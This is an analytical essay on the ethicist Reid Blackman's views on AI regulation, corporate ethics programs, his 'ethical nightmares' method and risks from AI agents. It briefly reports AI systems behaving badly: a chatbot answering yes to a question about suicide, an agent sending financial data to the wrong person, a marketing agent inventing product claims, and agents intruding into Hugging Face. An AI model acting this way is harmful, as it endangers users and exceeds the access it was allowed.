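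It is also unclear whether a law against the gravest harms would have stopped the Bing launch. Blackman told Wolf that the exchange with Roose could be creepy and relatively harmless, but he mentioned another chatbot that had in effect answered yes when someone asked it whether to kill themselves. The same kind of product can produce both conversations, and its maker can't know beforehand which one a user will have. A ban on bad outcomes would come too late for a user who had already been harmed. This may be why Blackman also wants governments to require certain controls, processes and policies, and to have third parties audit them. That is a much bigger demand than a ban, and it comes close to making the kind of program he sells compulsory.

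But Blackman doubts that a generic standard can achieve what such a law would. In April 2026 he devoted an episode of his podcast, *Ethical Machines*, to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. He described himself as "a bit of a skeptic" and asked whether the standard prevents harm.

### Canada, the American states and Europe

In 2023 Blackman said on Pondering AI that he was advising Canada on its federal AI regulations, though he didn't describe his advice. The government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

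He expected even less from the United States. He put the chance that Congress would soon understand AI well enough to regulate it at "slim to none," and guessed that an effective federal law might take seven to ten years. Until then, he predicted, state laws would leave companies with something roughly equivalent to a federal law. New York might be stricter than Indiana on one point and more lenient on another, so a company couldn't simply follow the strictest state. It could combine the toughest rule on every point into one national standard, or accept some risk and pay the occasional fine. Some companies already applied California's privacy rules to every American because they couldn't tell who lived in California.

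The states did legislate. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, but then postponed it. Texas and California followed with AI laws in 2025. But California's law on the most powerful models applies to the few companies that develop them, while Colorado's applies to employers, lenders and their suppliers, so a bank can't base a national standard for loan decisions on California's law. Blackman's reasoning works for privacy, where many states regulate the same thing, but it will apply to AI only if more states regulate the same uses.

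He also didn't foresee that the federal government would try to undo the patchwork of state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." Washington has nevertheless intervened in the release of the most advanced models, through export controls and a nominally voluntary framework, and an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. That is closer to what Microsoft proposed in 2023 than to what Blackman wanted for people applying for jobs and mortgages. At the end of 2026 the patchwork remains, with little sign of the national standard he expected it to produce.

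In 2023 Blackman considered the United States far behind the European Union, whose AI Act was close to passing and concentrated on high-risk uses, as he does. The Act became law in 2024, but according to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, with effect from December 2026. The EU found it easier to forbid one specific and obvious wrong than to make companies follow procedures, which gives some support to Blackman's advice to begin with the worst harms.

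### What ethics costs, and who pays for the advice

Emily Gorcenski had raised the question of penalties a month before the Microsoft essay, in her January 2023 review of *Ethical Machines*. She credits Blackman with constructive guidance, which most companies' ethics statements lack. But Gorcenski, who worked on medical devices before she became a technology consultant, finds his approach far short of what medicine has. After terrible abuses, medical researchers got the Nuremberg Code and later the Belmont Report, along with ways to deal with people who break the rules. She thinks AI developers who recklessly disregard ethical norms should likewise face consequences, and that rules must sometimes cut off the flow of money. In her reading, Blackman handles problems one at a time with some high-level guidance from executives, and won't say that behaving ethically might mean giving up millions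 or billions of dollars.

Blackman's statements over the next few months answer part of this. He called for enforcement with real penalties, and he criticised Microsoft for taking a large financial opportunity that he thought it should have postponed. He had also predicted that some companies would simply pay their fines. To deter those companies, a fine has to be large enough to outweigh the chance of not being caught. If ignoring a rule earns a company $10 million, which it keeps, and regulators catch one offender in five, any fine below $50 million leaves the company better off on average. Blackman doesn't say how large fines should be or who should impose them, so he leaves unanswered Gorcenski's complaint that nobody has put such a system in place.

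She also suggests that the book has this gap because Blackman, like her, is a consultant with high-paying clients. She doesn't accuse him of ethics-washing, which means using talk of ethics as public relations, but he does have a conflict of interest. Blackman told Pondering AI that he is not an activist and doesn't tell companies what their ethical conclusions should be. His principled reason is that he thinks reasonable companies can differ, but this approach also helps an adviser keep clients. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counts.

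Blackman's Microsoft essay shows some independence, though writing it about a client would have been harder. He estimated in 2023 that more than half of companies had no AI ethics program, because "they don't feel the pain yet," and said that only strict, well-enforced rules would change this. Such rules would also be good for his business, since those companies would then need advice. His interest in regulation doesn't make his argument for it wrong, and he may well have been right about the companies. On his podcast in May 2026, he cited a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey in which 85% of companies gave employees no training on AI risks.

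Blackman's comparison of ethicists to lawyers doesn't remove the conflict, because a lawyer is supposed to serve the client who pays, while an ethicist is there largely to protect people who don't, such as job applicants and patients. An ethicist's role is more like a financial auditor's. The audited company also pays its auditor, but the law requires the audit and regulators can punish a dishonest auditor. Blackman's proposal for compulsory third-party audits could give ethics work similar protection, provided the auditors answer to someone other than the company.

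### Why he started saying "nightmares"

Blackman had used the language of risk because executives were uncomfortable with ethics. In 2023 he decided that they should overcome that discomfort. *How to Avoid the Ethical Nightmares of Emerging Technology* appeared that year in *Harvard Business Review*'s "Big Ideas" series. Before it came out, he told Pondering AI that one of his working titles was "Corporations Need To Stop Being Afraid To Say The Word Ethics." He already disliked softer phrases such as "responsible AI." An ethical nightmare is a specific, severe outcome that a company must avoid, and he expects people to recognize one when they see it.

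Blackman calls an ethical nightmare an "anti-goal." In his approach, a company's ethics statement lists its nightmares instead of lofty aims such as saving humanity, and the company writes guardrails to prevent those nightmares. The first phase of a program may deal only with nightmares, and the second adds outcomes that are merely pretty bad. At this stage, he used nightmares to improve the ethics statement and still recommended the rest of the program. He did not offer them as a replacement for it until 2026.

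Blackman extended the argument to other technologies because he thought companies would soon adopt several at once. He said on Pondering AI that he expected this within two to four years. By the time of that interview, he preferred the term "digital ethical risks." Each technology has its own likely nightmares. Quantum computing, like machine learning, can produce results that nobody can explain. He thinks people are confused about who governs a blockchain because they wrongly assume that nobody controls it. Virtual reality delivers content, so a company has to ask what is suitable for children. He also worried about what happens when these technologies work together.

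Stern Strategy Group, which represents Blackman as a speaker, lists him as the volunteer chief ethics officer of the Government Blockchain Association, a non-profit, so his interest in blockchain was partly an outside commitment. The article was probably too broad as a forecast of what companies would need to worry about. Generative AI was the technology that spread through ordinary offices in those years, and his 2026 book is about AI.

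### Chatbots at work and human extinction

In 2023, the generative AI risk Blackman stressed most was false information. He told Wolf that a chatbot has no concept of truth, because it produces whatever words are statistically likely to come next. Someone who asks it for medical or financial advice may get harmful advice that reads well, and people who want to spread lies can use it to produce them in bulk. He expected companies to save money on junior marketing staff and copywriters because he thought chatbots wrote like novices at best, though current models write better than that.

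He also worried that employers didn't know how their staff were using AI. When he asked companies whether anyone used ChatGPT or Bing at work, they couldn't tell him. A company that believes it has no AI won't set up a program for it. By March 2025 he was describing a further difficulty. On his podcast, he and Jason Stanley, who works on managing such risks, discussed the many people who work on an AI system before it becomes a product. The company that uses the product is responsible for what happens to its customers, but other firms made many of the important choices.

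Blackman himself has said much less about human extinction than about these present harms, and has left the subject to guests on his podcast. In March 2025 the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued there that nobody can reliably control AI or align it with human values, and Blackman wrote that listeners might wonder whether giving AI ever more capabilities is a "potentially life-threatening mistake." The podcast directory PodcastAI lists a May 2025 episode called "Should We Ignore Claims about AI's Existential Threat?" In 2026 Blackman twice re-aired an interview with Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who think an AI as intelligent as a person would be free to reject the values its makers gave it.

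This emphasis suits his work, because a bank can do something about a biased loan model but very little about human extinction. But his case for regulation applies at least as well to extinction. If competition leads companies to release a chatbot before checking it, it could also lead them to release something far more dangerous, and extinction would deprive people of the basic goods of life more than any other harm. In May 2026, Blackman said his greatest fear was the collapse of shared reality, a larger version of the misinformation he had warned about in 2023. No single company could cause or prevent that collapse by itself either.

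## AI agents and the 2026 break with the standard approach

A company has more control over what its own staff do with AI, but by 2026 Blackman thought the programs he had helped set up were failing to control even that. In *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, published in April of that year, he compares the old guidance to a guidebook for cats. It works well for a cat, but an owner who then gets a tiger wouldn't just update it. The cat is narrow AI, and the tiger is the generative AI and AI agents that companies have since acquired.

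He calls the old guidance the standard approach, in which a company starts from its values, turns them into a company-wide policy and imposes procedures from the top. All Tech Is Human's announcement of a launch event, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge Book Release*, says he considers this approach "utterly inadequate." In a 2026 interview with People Managing People, a podcast on personnel management, he acknowledged that he had practised it for eight years and defended it in his first book, *Ethical Machines*. He still thinks it was reasonable for narrow AI, but he said readers could use what he thought were the book's "fourth and seventh" chapters as kindling. It is unclear which chapters he meant, because the fourth is about privacy and his complaints fit the later material on ethics statements and company programs much better.

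### What makes agents different

Blackman defines an AI agent as a language model that is connected to other tools and has some autonomy. The tools might include the internet, a customer database or another AI. Autonomy means that the user sets the goal and the software works out the steps. For example, someone who asks an agent to write emails to the company's five best customers no longer has to specify which database to open and which searches to run.

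Blackman thinks an AI agent is closer to a commercial jet or a nuclear plant than to the colleague people tend to picture, according to The Pedowitz Group, whose founder interviewed him in June 2026. One danger is a cascading failure, in which a mistake in one part of the system becomes the input for the next. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent and nobody catches them, about one run in ten contains a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096) that later steps may build on.

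Other failures arise only when parts are combined. In Blackman's example, an agent can read a database of customers' financial information and send email. It should send a file to Barry Johnson but sends it to Brian Johnson, who should never have seen the data. Neither the database alone nor an email program without access to it could have caused this leak, so a reviewer who approved each tool separately would have missed the risk. Autonomy makes review harder because nobody chose the agent's steps in advance, and it may take different ones next time.

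Amateurs also build many agents. In 2022 Blackman was already warning about "citizen data scientists," employees who build models without a data scientist's training. Companies now encourage staff in any department to make their own assistants with tools such as Claude Code. A legal executive at one large company told Blackman that the company wasn't on fire, but that everybody seemed to be holding a flamethrower. He doubts that the employees building these assistants know the risks or which checks to add.

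Companies were wary of agents but tried them anyway. In a survey that Fortune (2025) reported in December, 9% of organisations had fully deployed agents and half were piloting them or exploring uses, but 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks.

### Why he gave up on policy first

Blackman's main complaint about the standard approach is that it is slow. His team can draft a policy in a couple of days. Then working groups, outside stakeholders, lawyers and top executives all comment on it before the board votes, which takes at least a year at a large company and sometimes two. The fastest he has seen is nine months. Afterwards somebody has to explain the policy to each department and adapt it to people's jobs, which can take years more.

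One of Blackman's clients, a Fortune 500 maker of consumer goods, rewrote its policy to cover generative AI. Blackman thought the new policy was probably the most robust that any of his clients had passed. But AI agents arrived while his team was still helping the company put it into practice, and they made the policy out of date.

He also thinks that no fixed list of procedures can fit tools that vary so much. In a made-up example, a policy produces 20 procedures, of which ten apply to a given agent and ten are irrelevant, and the list omits another ten things the team should do. The team could comply perfectly and still leave out half of what it should do.

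Blackman also used to recommend that the chief data officer or chief analytics officer own the program. He now says these executives got their jobs by managing technical teams, and that nobody taught them how to win over the heads of personnel, marketing or operations. At one bank, the head of AI innovation was building a program with Blackman's firm when the model risk department found out and claimed the subject for itself. At another company, a department head refused to apply a policy the company had already passed.

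One of Blackman's colleagues concluded from such cases that clients didn't care about ethics. In 2022 Blackman had called a lack of corporate will the only obstacle, but he disagreed with his colleague because most of the people he dealt with wanted to do the right thing. His first idea was to train technology executives to lead organisational change. He later decided the task itself was too big, because so many senior people had to agree before anyone could make much progress.

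All this counts more against procedures than against commitments. A promise never to sell customer data to a third party doesn't go out of date when a company starts using agents. The philosopher Robert Trumbull (2026) even thinks agents make advance rules more important. In *An ethicist's take*, he argues that companies and policymakers should decide beforehand what agents may not treat as a tool. His main example is an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a rule probably has to come from company leadership, since no project team has authority over everyone else's agents.

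Blackman's own forecast also weakens the argument from speed a little. He told Pedowitz that he expects AI to take five to ten years to cause real upheaval in large organisations, while Pedowitz expects two or three. On Blackman's timetable, a policy that takes 18 months could arrive before most of the upheaval, but it would do nothing about the agents employees are building now.

### Three questions and a worksheet

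Under the new method, an organisation identifies its ethical nightmares with AI, works out what resources it needs to avoid them, and decides how it will train people to use those resources well.

A nightmare has to be specific enough to act on. "Data gets leaked" is too vague, but a team can tell from the email to the wrong Johnson where it needs a safeguard. Blackman finds executives much better at describing nightmares than at discussing values. When he asked boards and executives what fair AI looks like, they stared at him or gave contradictory answers. When he then translated fairness into procedures, such as checking for bias at each stage of development, they got bored. But a head of personnel knows it would be a nightmare to discover that the company's software had kept women over forty from getting interviews, and can explain that to a data scientist without jargon.

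Blackman's ENC teams, which draw members from several departments, work through the questions. If a company wants to buy a hiring tool, he would include people from human resources, data science, and legal, risk or compliance. Ideally someone from the vendor would also join, because the vendor is responsible for some of the safeguards. Companies form these teams where they need them, so human resources can have one even if marketing doesn't.

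A team fills in a shared worksheet as it follows a seven-step method. It lists the nightmares and the paths that could lead to each, scores how likely each path is and how bad the outcome would be, and uses the scores to decide what to deal with first. It then works out what resources and training it needs, judges whether the risk has fallen far enough to deploy the system, and plans how to monitor it afterwards.

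If a team rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) ranks below a fairly common nuisance (3 × 2), which is the wrong order for a method meant to prevent nightmares.

A company can ask the same questions about a project, a department or the whole organisation, up to the board. Department teams mainly help project teams, for instance by keeping an inventory of known nightmares and a library of ways to avoid them. Blackman calls this "cascading enablement as opposed to cascading rule-giving."

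Under Blackman's new approach, the AI ethics committee would check the teams' work instead of reviewing each project from scratch. In 2022 he thought the committee might decide every case, but he now expects a central board to be overwhelmed as agents multiply. A company can also pilot the method with two or three teams over ten weeks, which it can't really do with a company-wide policy.

### The marketing agent

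One of Blackman's examples is a marketing agent that invents product features. Suppose it writes 1,000 advertisements and 20 contain a false claim. A data scientist can give it better product data and test it more thoroughly, which might halve that to 10. The marketing manager knows where a person should check the copy. If reviewers catch 80% of the remaining 10, 2 get through. Review without the better data would let 4 through, so the two specialists do better together than either would alone.

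Blackman also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine more than they should. If the reviewers trust the agent too much and catch only 40% of its errors, 6 false advertisements get through, more than the 4 that careful reviewers would have missed with the original, less accurate agent. This danger is realistic because a reviewer who finds one error in every 100 advertisements will be tempted to stop looking hard. So a company that makes its software more accurate may have to put more effort into training.

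Somebody must still decide whether 2 is acceptable. It might be if the agent invented an extra colour, but not if it wrongly told people with a nut allergy that a snack was safe. Blackman leaves that decision to the client, as he always has.

### What the teams could miss

A company could avoid disaster and still treat people rather badly. Blackman answers that people agree much more readily about what would be terrible than about what would be ideal, and that nightmares motivate them in a way that procedures never did. This is a good reason to begin with nightmares, but not to stop there. A customer service agent that is slightly worse at understanding people with foreign accents may never strike anyone on the team as a nightmare, yet over several years it could do more harm than one leaked file. A company would need something like the second phase he proposed in 2023 to address outcomes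 that are bad but not disastrous.

Nightmares are also hard to list in advance for tools that Blackman himself calls unpredictable. He points out that engineers routinely look for ways a plane could break before it flies, but they can draw on decades of crash investigations, while ENC teams have only a few years' experience of agents. A list of nightmares will help with failures that somebody has already seen. For other failures, a team will probably do better to block the harmful outcome than to try to guess everything that could cause it. If a person has to approve any email that contains client data, the company has some protection whether the agent picks the wrong Johnson or fails in a way nobody imagined.

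When a failure does get through, Blackman says, finding out who or what is at fault is like investigating a helicopter crash, where the problem could lie with the design, the maintenance crew or the pilot. He would hold whoever approved the agent largely responsible, but not for failures they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. That seems fair to the employee, but someone still needs to answer to the customer whose file leaked, and the obvious candidate is the company.

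The method is weakest on the question of who can stop a project. Blackman wants to give front-line teams more accountability, provided they have the training and tools for it. But the business owner on a team usually wants the agent to launch, and the team's decision depends on how much risk the company will accept. Unless someone senior sets that limit, a cautious data scientist has little to support an objection. Setting it, however, gives the company a small central policy again. A project team at Microsoft would have had little chance of delaying the 2023 chatbot launch against executives' wishes. The department head who ignored a board's policy could presumably ignore an ENC team too.

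The teams may face the same bottleneck. Blackman says that a company can skip them for minor uses, but according to The Pedowitz Group he also considers almost every use of agents high-risk. If so, almost every agent needs a team, and the same few lawyers and data scientists will have to sit on most of them. They could save time by reusing worksheets from similar agents, but only if the agents are less varied than he says.

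### Whether ethics work makes companies faster

Blackman used to scoff at consultants who said that AI ethics speeds a company up, as good brakes let a driver go faster. The claim would have helped him sell more, but he thought it was false. AI agents changed his mind. He now says that a company that can't steer its agents will obviously go off course, and he prefers to compare ethics to a steering wheel instead of brakes. He also says that heads of personnel, operations and marketing have begun to see the danger, whereas previously only technology executives took an interest.

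Executives' worries don't show that his method will make them faster. He makes a better argument when he discusses bans, which he calls "a stopgap measure at best." A company that can't tell safe uses of AI from dangerous ones has to forbid both or gamble on both, so learning to tell them apart may let it use more AI. Fortune's survey fits this, since 39% of respondents restricted agents to supervised uses or non-core processes. But the survey doesn't show that ENC teams would loosen those restrictions safely. Blackman's own evidence is that he uses AI more than most people he meets, which he attributes to knowing when to distrust it.

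A pilot could test the claim by comparing how quickly teams with and without the method launch their agents, and how often those agents then fail. No pilot results or independent reviews of the method seem to have appeared so far. Blackman sells training in the trademarked method through a site called The Ethical Nightmare Challenge. The site offers a basic course that comes with the book, and *ENC Team Leader Training*, with 29 lessons and a certification. He once rejected the view that is now part of his case for the method, even though it would have helped his sales.

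### The case against "responsible use"

In August 2026 the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney attacked an assumption behind all of this, that one can recognise the harms of AI and still leave room for responsible use. Bender and Muldowney (2026) call that position untenable in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*. They object less to individual users than to the companies behind the technology, and they think people who defend a middle ground end up "carrying water for these clearly bad actors."

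One of Bender and Muldowney's six problems is what they call exceptionalism, the belief that AI is dangerous for people in general but safe for oneself because one checks every output. They ask how such users could know this. Blackman comes close to exceptionalism when he says that he can do so much with AI because he verifies information and resists his inclination to trust the computer. The marketing example partly supports their doubt, because reviewers who catch only 40% of the errors don't see the other 60%.

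They recommend separating the many technologies sold as AI, so that people don't trust chatbots just because another technology, such as software that reads scanned text, is useful. Blackman partly does this by distinguishing narrow AI, generative AI and agents. They also recommend asking what need an AI system is supposed to meet and whether something else could meet it. Blackman's three questions leave out this step, though he could easily add it. Without it, a team might spend weeks making an agent safer when the job never needed one.

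Blackman disagrees with Bender and Muldowney about abstaining from generative AI. He compares company bans on it to telling teenagers not to have sex, and expects the bans to work about as well. Bender and Muldowney could answer that widespread use owes a lot to marketing and doesn't mean the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also want evidence that the tools work as advertised, which is now easy to provide for some jobs, such as programming, and harder for others. Their argument gives a company that hasn't yet adopted agents a reason to hesitate, but it is much less useful to a manager whose staff already use them and who has to decide now which databases those agents may open.
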